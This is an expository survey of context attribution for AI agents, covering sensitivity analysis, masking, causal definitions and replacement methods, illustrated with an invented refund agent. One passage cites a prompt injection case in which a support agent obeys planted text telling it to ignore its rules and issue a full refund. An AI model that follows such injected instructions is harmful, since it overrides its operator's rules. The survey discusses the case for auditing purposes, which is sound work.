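# Attributing AI agent actions to the context that caused them

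## Agents, their context and sensitivity analysis

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund, and ordinary software carries them out. The model bases each choice on its context, a text that contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, documents, the results of earlier actions and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. Context attribution is the attempt to establish which parts of that text led to a given action. The direct way to find out is to remove or alter part of the text, run the model again, and check whether the action becomes less likely. Engineers have run the same kind of experiment, called sensitivity analysis, on computer models of rivers and nuclear plants since the 1970s.

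An auditor may need to know why an agent acted even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a scenario in which a customer-service agent answers a question about a delayed shipment by issuing a refund. No error occurs and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for failures finds nothing. A stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores led the agent to issue this one.

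Attributing an agent's actions to its context is related to two other lines of research: training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside the model. For example, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) copies internal activations from one run into another and records the change in the log-probability of a file-moving command.

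### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers from September 2025, defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, producing either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call, which can be after hundreds of calls.

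Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, sends the whole history with every query, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An earlier step can therefore affect a later action only through text still in the prompt, or through changes to files and databases that the agent then reads back as text. For attribution, this means an analyst who has the prompt has the complete input to the agent's choice.

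In practice, however, some of the context can be encrypted. When a conversation grows too long for the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query), Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The context also includes the model's earlier reasoning, partly in encrypted form. An outside auditor could delete an encrypted item and rerun the model, but could not read or edit its contents.

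Qian and colleagues write the loop in symbols. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, and the model, with parameters θ, produces an action a_t from the distribution π_θ(· | H_t), where the history is

H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t).

The first observation, o_0, is the initial input, such as the system prompt or the user's request. Later observations are tool outputs and retrieved documents or memories.

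### Components, masks and action scores

The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses an action, including a good deal that the user never sees. In a typical agent it contains:

- instructions from the operator (the system prompt and, in Codex, a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask permission), plus any standing instructions from the user
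- definitions of the tools the model may call
- the user's request
- documents that a search has fetched
- outputs of earlier tool calls
- the model's own earlier reasoning, messages and calls
- memory, meaning notes that the agent saved outside the context window and has since read back in, and summaries that stand in for older history

A component is a piece of this text that the analyst treats as one unit, and the analyst chooses how large each piece is. Qian and colleagues begin with whole observations and actions, then divide the influential ones into sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, work mainly with sentences from the start. Some related papers use the word differently. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) applies it to an agent's functional parts, such as perception and memory, and *Towards Unified Attribution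 in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) to neurons and layers.

The action is the tool call or message whose causes the analyst wants to know. Qian and colleagues also count internal reasoning steps as actions. For an audit, it is simpler to use "action" only for output that leaves the model and has an effect, and to treat earlier reasoning as another component.

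Suppose the context has d components. A mask is a list v of d zeros and ones, with a one for each component that stays and a zero for each that goes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a function on masks that carries over directly to agents:

f(v) = the probability that the model produces the recorded action when its context contains only the components that v keeps.

The action score f is the quantity the analyst measures after each change to the context. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole tool call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. The analyst can compute this probability by feeding in the recorded tokens, without waiting for the model to repeat the action. An attribution score is a number that a method computes for one component of the context from the values of f.

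When a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the alternative is to sample the model several times and count how often its output changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this. One of its prompts poses an arithmetic problem about a jigsaw puzzle and has three components. Removing the requirement to convert units changed all five sampled answers, while removing the instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none. Removing the size of the puzzle and the working speeds changed only one answer in five, even though the problem can't be solved without them. The model had fallen back on a small generic number of hours, which usually matched the original answer. Because an action score measures whether the output changes, it can be low even when removing a component makes the model reach the same output in a different way.

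### What engineers mean by sensitivity analysis

We can evaluate the function f at any input, though each evaluation takes computation, but its formula is too complicated to read. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) defines sensitivity analysis, in its most general sense, as the study of how a system's inputs relate to and influence its outputs. The inputs, which the field calls factors, may be physical parameters or starting conditions. They may also be switches that select between modelling choices, and a mask is a row of such switches.

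Sensitivity analysis grew out of the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that plans trials so that a limited number of them reveals as much as possible. The statistician Ronald Fisher formalised such planning in the 1920s and 1930s. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a milestone but suggests 1905 as a possible starting date for the field, the year Karl Pearson proposed an index that links two variables whose relation is not a straight line. Factorial designs, which vary several factors in combination to separate the effect of each factor alone from their joint effects, spread in the 1950s. When computers became widely available in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers carried these designs over from laboratories and fields to simulations. In 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a method for dividing the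 variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations, which is now a standard tool in engineering and environmental science.

The older designs were shaped by the need to repeat noisy field trials. The move to computers removed this need because a simulation, as Razavi and colleagues point out, typically gives identical results for identical inputs. With language models, the need for repetition depends on what the analyst measures. The computed probability of a recorded action should barely change when the measurement is repeated, but a count of sampled answers is noisy and needs replicates, as a field trial does.

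Hydrologists, nuclear-safety analysts and epidemiologists all use sensitivity analysis. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies it to a model that computes the stress in a material under a given strain. The model has ten uncertain parameters. One, varied on its own, accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the computed stress, and two accounted for none. An engineer can use these results to decide which parameter to measure more carefully.

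Sensitivity analysis divides mainly into local and global methods. Local analysis changes some inputs around a reference point and holds the rest fixed, while global analysis varies all the inputs together across their whole range. For an agent, the natural reference point is the full context as the model received it. A local analysis removes single components from that context, and a global one tests many masks, including some that remove most of the text. Specialists have argued for decades that local analysis misses effects that appear only when several inputs change at once. Yet Tarantola and colleagues surveyed 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis and found that global methods still made up only about a fifth. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of the methods and partly to habit.

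Machine-learning researchers use "local" and "global" differently from engineers. In machine learning, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all its inputs. An auditor's question about one refund is local in this sense, but the auditor can still answer it with an analysis that is global in the engineers' sense, by varying every component of that one context.

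The analogy with sensitivity analysis is weaker when it comes to the probability distribution over the inputs, which Francom and Nachtsheim note a global analysis generally needs. In engineering, that distribution usually represents uncertainty about a quantity such as the strength of a metal or the flow of a river. But we know which documents were in an agent's context, so a distribution over them has to be chosen by convention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw masks uniformly, so that each component of the context has an even chance of being kept or removed. This is reasonable, but a different convention can produce different attribution scores from the same model and context.

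### Interpretation as sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis that developed largely apart from the older field and without fully crediting it. For example, in 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed how to split a function into terms for single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on, and Sobol' built on that decomposition. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as "partial dependence", and many who use the whole decomposition, under the name functional analysis of variance, do not know where it came from. Ablation analysis, which changes a learning algorithm's settings step by step to see which matter, closely resembles the one-factor-at-a-time methods used by engineers. Sensitivity analysts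 had also been grouping inputs for decades before the practice became a topic in machine learning. Grouping is relevant to agents because every component of a context is a group of tokens.

Scholbeck and colleagues support the general claim by describing machine learning as a chain of functions. One function turns data and settings into a trained model, another turns the model and some data into an explanation, and sensitivity analysis applies to any function with inputs and outputs. This argument is less persuasive than the history, because if sensitivity analysis is the study of how outputs depend on inputs, nearly every explanation of a model counts as sensitivity analysis almost by definition.

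The practical side of the argument is stronger. Sensitivity analysts have settled routines, such as using a method that needs little computation to discard inputs with little influence before a more demanding method examines the rest. They also state the purpose of an analysis before choosing a method, such as finding the most important inputs or finding those that can safely be ignored. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that in machine learning the method often determines what "importance" means, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Razavi and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis methods also rest on different philosophies and sometimes give conflicting answers to the same problem.

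Scholbeck and colleagues also note that analysing a predictive model can show that a feature changes the prediction, but not that it causes the real-world outcome. This limitation matters much less for agents, since the action under study is the model's own output. A second limitation applies fully to agents. When inputs normally occur together, changing only one of them produces cases unlike those in the training data. For example, if a context contains a tool call but not the tool's reply, the model's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it used the reply in the original run.

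The paper covers supervised learning, not agents, but the pattern it describes has continued. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present their method as closely based on machine-learning work that attributes predictions to features and training examples. There are some signs of contact between machine learning and sensitivity analysis, however. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies Sobol's approach to the internal parts of language models and cites the sensitivity-analysis literature for it.

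### A refund with three removable components

An invented example combines these definitions. An online shop's support agent issues a refund after a customer writes about an order. The analyst keeps the system prompt and the customer's request fixed, and can remove three components: the tool output T, which reads "order delayed", and two policy documents, D1 and D2, which state the same refund rule. The action is the refund call, and the action score is its probability, which is 0.90 if T and at least one of the documents are present, and 0.05 otherwise.

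| Mask (T, D1, D2) | Tool output T | Document D1 | Document D2 | Refund probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | kept | kept | kept | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 0 | kept | kept | removed | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | kept | removed | kept | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 0 | kept | removed | removed | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 1 | removed | kept | kept | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 0 | removed | kept | removed | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 1 | removed | removed | kept | 0.05 |
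| 0, 0, 0 | removed | removed | removed | 0.05 |

With T, D1 and D2 equal to one when present and zero when absent, a single formula gives all eight values:

f = 0.05 + 0.85 × T × (D1 + D2 − D1 × D2).

The expression in brackets equals one when at least one document is present, so a second copy of the rule doesn't change its value. In Fisher's terms, the table is a full factorial design with three factors at two levels each.

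The 0.05 remains when all three components are removed. It comes from the system prompt, the customer's request and whatever the model learned in training. These receive no attribution scores because they don't vary. An instruction in the system prompt to favour the customer might be responsible for the whole pattern, and we couldn't detect this from the eight rows.

With three components, the analyst can fill in every row. Twenty components would need 1,048,576 rows, so for a real agent the analyst has to choose which rows to measure and how to combine them into one number per component.

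## What it means for a piece of context to cause an action

An auditor who says that a document caused a refund could mean that the refund would not have happened without it, that the document was enough by itself, that it made the refund more likely, or that it contained a rule justifying the refund. One document can meet some of these descriptions and fail others. For a component C of the context:

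- C is necessary for the action if removing C from the full context makes the action improbable.
- C is sufficient if the action stays probable when C is the only component left.
- C contributes if adding it raises the action's probability, given a stated choice of the other components.
- C supports the action if its content is evidence or justification for it, whether or not the model used it.

Running the model with different parts of the context masked can show whether a piece of context was necessary for an action, was sufficient for it, or contributed to it. Support is a relation between two texts, and a reader can judge it without running the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) calls attribution "contributive" when it identifies what produced an output and "corroborative" when it identifies what supports it.

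A model can cite a document that supports its answer but did not help produce it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that confirms it. They also traced which internal parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model affect its decision to add a citation. That decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document, and they conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering.

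### Probability drop and probability hold

Qian and colleagues measure necessity and sufficiency with two scores. If a is the recorded action, H the full context and H∖C the context without C, the probability drop is

Drop(C) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H∖C),

and the probability hold is

Hold(C) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | H).

A large drop means the action becomes much less likely without C. Hold is near zero if the action is about as likely with C alone as with the full context, and strongly negative if it is much less likely with C alone. In the refund example, the system prompt and the customer's request always stay in place, so "C alone" means C together with those two. The table uses natural logarithms.

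| Components tested | Refund probability without them | Drop | Refund probability with them alone | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| D1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| D2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| D1 and D2 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| T and D1 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.90 | 0 |

Among the single components, only the tool output T has a positive drop. Each component by itself leaves the probability of a refund at 0.05, the same as with no components, so hold shows no effect for any of them. The refund rule in D1 and D2 clearly played a part in the refund, but the analyst can see this only by testing pairs.

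Qian and colleagues add the two scores. The full-context term cancels, leaving log p(a | C) − log p(a | H∖C), which compares C alone with everything except C. The sum is 0 for T and −2.89 for each document, so it ranks T first and does not show that the documents mattered.

Measurements on real models also show that context can be sufficient for a result without being fully necessary. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) used attribution methods to rank the six passages given to models with each multiple-choice question about cybersecurity. In one test, on a 32-billion-parameter model, the top three passages alone recovered all of the accuracy gained from all six. Removing those three lost only 44 percent of that gain, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information.

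### When removing a cause changes nothing

Liu and colleagues, in their slides, gloss a low leave-one-out score as "unimportant, little change in likelihood". The full argument from "removing it changed nothing" to "it was not a cause" runs as follows:

1. The analyst removed C and reran the model, and the action was just as likely as before.
2. The rerun shows what the model would have done originally if C had been absent.
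3. The action therefore did not depend on C.
4. The causes of an action are the things it depended on.
5. C was therefore not a cause.

Even if the measurement is accurate and the deletion leaves natural-looking text, the argument fails because an effect need not depend on each of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory defined causation through chains of dependence, already accepted this.

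Redundancy is the simplest case in which an effect does not depend on its cause. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. The fire does not depend on either match alone, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and documents D1 and D2 are an example. Testing each document separately would lead us to conclude that neither caused the refund, but removing both cuts the refund probability from 0.90 to 0.05.

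In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire because the first shoots. The death does not depend on the first assassin, since the second would have fired. Similarly, an agent might search for the refund policy, find D1 and issue the refund, but would have searched again and found D2 if D1 had been missing. If the analyst deletes D1 and lets the agent continue, the refund still happens, even though D1 produced the original refund and D2 was never in the original context.

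In a variant of this case, both candidate causes are present and one outranks the other. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance. They would still have advanced if either one had been silent. Lewis's later theory, from 2000, is therefore based on altering an event instead of removing it. A different order from the major would have changed what the soldiers did, but a different order from the sergeant would not. Similarly, suppose an operator and a customer both ask an agent for a refund, and the model follows the operator whenever they disagree. Deleting either request wouldn't change what the agent does, but rewriting the operator's request would.

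Opposing effects can also hide a cause. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes a toy agent in which a retrieved value directly determines half of the outcome. A later tool call, which copies the retrieved value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise, determines the other half. In a run where the tool call reverses the value, changing the retrieved value while holding the random draws fixed moves the two halves by equal amounts in opposite directions. The overall effect is exactly zero, although the direct effect has a size of 0.25. More reruns would not help, because the zero isn't sampling noise.

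### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea that effects depend on their causes, but allow the tester to change other things first. Their subject is actual causation, which concerns particular events (this match and this fire) and not general tendencies. Applied to D1 and the refund, their definition has three conditions:

- D1 was in the context and the refund happened.
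- Under some setting of the other factors, removing D1 prevents the refund. With D1 present the refund must still happen under that setting, and also if the tester applies only part of the setting or returns any remaining factors to their original values.
- No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

The definition is deterministic, so we can count a refund probability of 0.90 as a refund and 0.05 as no refund. D1 passes because the refund depends on it once the tester removes D2, and D2 passes by the same argument. T passes without any other change. A page of opening hours that never affects the refund fails under every setting. This improves on leave-one-out, which gives both D1 and the opening hours a score of zero.

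The requirement about original values handles pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Without the requirement, Billy's throw would seem to be a cause, because the shattering would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. The requirement excludes his throw because his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we restore that fact while Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives.

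This works only if the causal model has a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Pearl note that if the only variables are the throws and the shattering, both throws come out as causes. An auditor who works with masks has the same problem, because a mask records that D1 and D2 were both in the context but not which of them the AI model's computation used. The two documents therefore get the same verdict even if the AI model used only one.

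One objection is that the tester has too much freedom in choosing settings. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two losing votes are not causes of the win, but they become causes if a third candidate is added who receives no votes. This is because they would matter in an imaginary setting where eight of the winner's supporters defect to the newcomer.

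Halpern's remedy lets the tester hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. D2 was in the context, so the tester may no longer remove it to test D1, and D1 is not a cause by itself. D1 and D2 together are a cause, and each is part of that cause. T is still a cause by itself. This verdict is more useful for an audit than Halpern and Pearl's original one because it distinguishes a component that the refund needed from components that could replace each other. The remedy also handles the agent that would have searched twice. The second search did not happen, so the tester holds that fact fixed while removing D1, and the refund disappears.

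Other cases remain awkward. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never poisoned it. Under the original definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival. Under the revised one, the antidote and the absence of poison are a joint cause, which Halpern finds "not so unreasonable" while granting that intuitions may differ. The proposed solution is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one, which requires someone to decide what is normal.

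*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) makes a more basic objection, that testing the dozens of definitions in this tradition on examples alone cannot produce agreement. It returns to an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. T and D1 together suffice for the refund, and D1 is necessary within that pair, so D1 qualifies as a cause. D2 and T qualify by the same test. An auditor can report which sets of components were enough for the action, and which members each set needed, without settling which definition is right.

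Tools for agents often test only for plain dependence. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the faulty step in a failed run, cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration, but it counts a step as responsible if replacing that step and rerunning the later ones changes the outcome. If D1 and D2 had come from separate retrieval steps, replacing either step alone would not have changed the outcome, so this test would have found neither responsible.

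### Tool descriptions, ignored instructions and missing warnings

An agent can't normally issue a refund unless its context describes a refund tool. The description is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient and provides no evidence that this customer deserves a refund. Suppose deleting it lowers the refund probability from 0.90 to one in a million. The drop in log probability is then 13.7, nearly five times the drop for the tool output T, so a ranking by drop would put the description at the top of every refund audit. Halpern and Pearl discuss the same problem with oxygen and fire. Oxygen can't be a cause if the analyst treats it as part of the background, but it might well be one in a study of fires on Mount Everest. The tool description is present in every conversation the agent has, including those that end without a refund, so it helps explain how the agent could issue refunds at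 all, but not why this customer got one. An auditor who wants to explain this customer's refund can reasonably keep the description fixed, provided they say so in the audit.

A prompt injection is text that someone plants where an agent will read it, in order to give the agent commands. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a support agent that obeys a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. Suppose the agent instead only explains the delay, so that this reply is the action to attribute. If the injected sentence makes no difference to the reply under any mask, it did not cause the reply, and a leave-one-out score of zero is correct. The same score was misleading for D1, and the analyst can distinguish the two cases only by removing other components as well.

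An agent that refuses an injected instruction may still react to it, for example by passing the conversation to a human. The injection is then a cause of the handover. A security team may want to know whether the injection could succeed in a different conversation. Halpern and Pearl treat this kind of prospective question as separate from actual causation, which concerns what has already happened.

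An agent may also act as it does because something is missing from its context. Suppose an agent issues a refund above $200 without the required manager's approval, after its search failed to fetch the approval rule. Deleting components of the context can't test the effect of a rule that was never there, so the analyst has to insert the rule and check whether the refund becomes less likely. Halpern and Pearl allow omissions as causes. In one of their examples, a doctor forgets to treat Billy on Monday, and this omission is a cause of Billy still being sick on Tuesday. But if the causal model includes the 99 other doctors in the hospital, who also didn't treat Billy, their omissions are causes too.

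Many other missing sentences would also have stopped the refund, such as a note that the customer had committed fraud before. To single out the missing approval rule, the auditor needs a standard for what the context should have contained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers. Most people blame the gardener and not the Queen, who didn't water them either. One response is that only abnormal omissions count as causes, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a formal theory of defaults to the definition of causation to repair what the paper calls a "serious defect". Another is that both omissions are causes but only one is worth mentioning. On either view, the analyst can't single out an omission just by editing the text and counting what changes, but must also judge what should have been there,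 which is a separate question from who is legally responsible for the omission.

### Answers the model already knew

A model may receive a passage that contains the answer to a question it could have answered from its training. Deleting the passage might then lower the probability of the answer only from 0.90 to 0.88. This is another case of redundancy, but one of the two sources is the model's memory, which the analyst can't remove by editing the context.

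Trinh and colleagues come close to removing it by comparing a base model with a copy that they trained further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Each of their 1,987 questions comes with three passages from that collection and three from a collection left out of this training. They applied four attribution methods to three models and compared how the methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and agreement at the top counts most. For the three methods that score passages by the probability of the response, scores shifted downwards after training.

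Trinh and colleagues regard the low agreement as a failure because, they argue, a passage contributes to an answer even if the model has already learned its content. They describe this as a contribution at the level of knowledge rather than text. Their argument is persuasive if the score is meant to identify evidence for the answer. But if the score is meant to measure whether the text affected this model's output, a lower score is correct once the model can answer without the text. Some of the disagreement may also have other causes, since further training can change a model in ways unrelated to its knowledge.

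They also adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, mostly by assuming that a relevant passage with little effect must repeat what the model had already learned. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a passage can also have little effect because another passage in the context repeats it, so a small effect alone was unlikely to show whether the model had already learned the passage.

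Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, alter the passages instead, much as Lewis altered the major's order. They take a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the new answer has the false value, it came from the passages, and if it has the original value, it came from memory. They discard the answers that fit neither description, about a fifth of them. They test five Qwen models of different sizes and one Llama model, using 800 questions for each.

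The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still cited a passage. An earlier version of the experiment left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rates.

A known difficulty for Lewis's theory is that it needs a limit on how large an alteration may be, because the sergeant would also have influenced the soldiers by shouting a different order before the major spoke. The measurements have the same difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the memory rate was 4.6 percent when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent for 120 to 200 years. A model that relied on the original passage may still reject an implausible edit. The test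 therefore partly measures which source the model follows when the passage and its memory conflict, even though they agreed in the original run.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could identify the answers from memory without such edits. They measured how often a method ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages; guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, tested on one model, scored 0.51. The best signals averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions at the exact position of the disputed value when it had the passages and when it did not.

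Even these signals mostly detect what the model knew rather than what it used. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when the passages contained a false value, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

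## What to change in the context and what to measure

Abbas and colleagues altered dates in the passages instead of deleting the passages, so they could tell whether answers came from the text or from memory. Every perturbation experiment depends on the choice of what to put in a component's place and which quantity to record afterwards. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method relies on such assumptions. They want every study to report how it defined an input's absence and what it compared the input with.

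### Kinds of replacement

In the refund example, the tool output T reads "order delayed". An analyst could change it in at least five ways.

| Change | What the model reads instead | Question the rerun answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | Does the refund depend on this text being there? |
| Mask token | a special symbol that stands for hidden text | Does it depend on the text, if the gap is visible? |
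| Neutral placeholder | "order status on file" | Does it depend on what the tool reported, given that it reported something? |
| Paraphrase | "the parcel is running late" | Does it depend on the wording? |
| Substitute | "order delivered" | Does it depend on the order being delayed rather than delivered? |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete components and mention placeholders as an alternative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses mask tokens. A paraphrase works best as a control. If the paraphrase lowers the refund probability as much as "order delivered" does, the model was probably reacting to the wording rather than the delay.

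Placeholders are hard to make neutral. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a simulated retail help desk, where an agent running on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B could call 16 tools or reply to the customer. At one order lookup in each conversation, the researchers replaced the true record with an error message, a record with a false order status, or a record with a payment method that wasn't the customer's. In many conversations, the agent's next action was nearly certain. In the others, the error message changed the most likely action in 15 of 22 cases, the false status in 6 of 20, and the false payment method in none of 16.

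The two replacements also led to different actions. Counting later points in the conversation as well, the error message changed the most likely action 28 times, 16 of them to a tool that rereads the shop's records. The false status changed it 15 times, never to one of those tools and 9 times to a tool that alters the records. So if an analyst replaced "order delayed" with an error message, the refund might become less likely only because the agent would look up the order again. That would show how the agent handles a failed lookup, but not whether the delay led to the refund.

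An analyst who doesn't want to rely on one substitute can average over several, and then has to decide where they come from. Suppose 5 percent of the shop's orders are delayed, but 40 percent of the orders that customers write in about are. The refund probability is 0.90 for a delayed order and 0.05 for any other. Sarpong and Commey's survey distinguishes three ways to define its value when T is absent:

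- With a single reference, such as "order delivered", it is 0.05.
- With a marginal average, over all the shop's orders, it is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.09.
- With a conditional average, over orders that fit the rest of the context, it is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39.

T therefore raises the refund probability by 0.85, 0.81 or 0.51. The conditional figure is the smallest because the customer's message already suggests a delay. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional values agree only when the inputs are independent, which the parts of a conversation rarely are.

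### The off-distribution objection

The objection to deletion is that it can leave an input unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), and that the model's behaviour on such an input is poor evidence about the original run. For example, if the reply to an order database call is deleted, the agent might apologise for a technical fault. The refund probability would then fall regardless of what the reply had said.

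Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, base their version of this objection on how people interpret a score. Readers expect it to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. But training does not settle how a model responds to inputs it never saw, so the response depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers used to initialise the model. For example, if a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, masking the word means comparing the model's answer with its answer to a mask token, which it never learned to classify. They consider another common version of the objection too weak, namely that we can't tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They answer that, for a single trained model,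 these causes don't need separating because the replacement is the only thing that changed.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered text is out-of-distribution for a model. They replaced 10 to 50 percent of the tokens in sentences from film reviews, and counted the result as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions, 93 to 99 percent of the sentences with mask tokens were out-of-distribution. With deletions, the figure was 20 to 81 percent, depending on which attribution method had chosen the tokens. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, it was only 1 to 11 percent. The choice of replacement also affected their rankings of attribution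 methods, which agreed across three sources of fluent text but not across the cruder replacements.

These results come from a small model and from deleting parts of single sentences. Deletions from an agent's context more often remove a whole document, and a prompt with two search results instead of three is still ordinary text. The objection applies much more to deletions that leave unusual text, such as a tool call without its reply.

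Gaps can also push a model's answers in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that tends to answer "healthy" when parts of the image are masked, even if the tumour is still visible. An agent might have a similar default, such as asking the customer for more details. Every deletion would then lower the refund probability, so every component would appear to have contributed. The analyst can check for this by deleting text that should be irrelevant, such as a page of opening hours, and seeing whether the probability still falls.

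Developers can reduce the problem by training the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, by adding copies of the training examples with at least half of the tokens removed. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average, but accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and it made almost no difference what replaced the missing tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also relies on a model that supports masking. Retraining doesn't help an auditor investigate a past refund, because the retrained model is not the one that issued it.

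Without retraining the model, the analyst can replace erased tokens with more plausible text. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, propose averaging the prediction over likely substitutes for each erased token. But when Hase and colleagues compared five kinds of replacement, models were regularly more than 10 points less accurate with such substitutes than with the best alternative. They took lower accuracy as a sign that the input was unfamiliar, but a fluent substitute can also lower accuracy by reversing the meaning of a sentence.

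Substitutes must also fit the rest of the context. If the customer has written that the parcel never arrived, "order delivered" contradicts this, and the rerun partly tests how the model resolves the contradiction. Xu and colleagues measured how much the preceding conversation helps the model predict a tool output, compared with the tool's description alone. When the true payment method had appeared earlier word for word, the conversation helped less with the false record than with the true one in 30 of 31 cases. False order statuses, which often contradicted the conversation only by implication, showed no clear pattern. An analyst could use this measure to reject substitutes that contradict the text literally, but would have to read the context to find those that contradict it by implication.

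The simplest repair for tool calls is to delete the call together with its reply. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the pair as one component in its benchmark of 1,351 agent trajectories. Deleting both leaves more natural text, but it changes the question to whether the agent would have issued the refund if it had never looked up the order.

Later text may also repeat what the analyst deleted. If a calculator has already added up some retrieved prices, deleting the prices may change nothing, because their total is still in the context. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid this on one of their benchmarks in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* by rerunning the later tools, so a calculator without its input returns an error. The score for the prices then includes both their effect through the calculator and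 the agent's reaction to the error message.

### Documents, sentences and tokens

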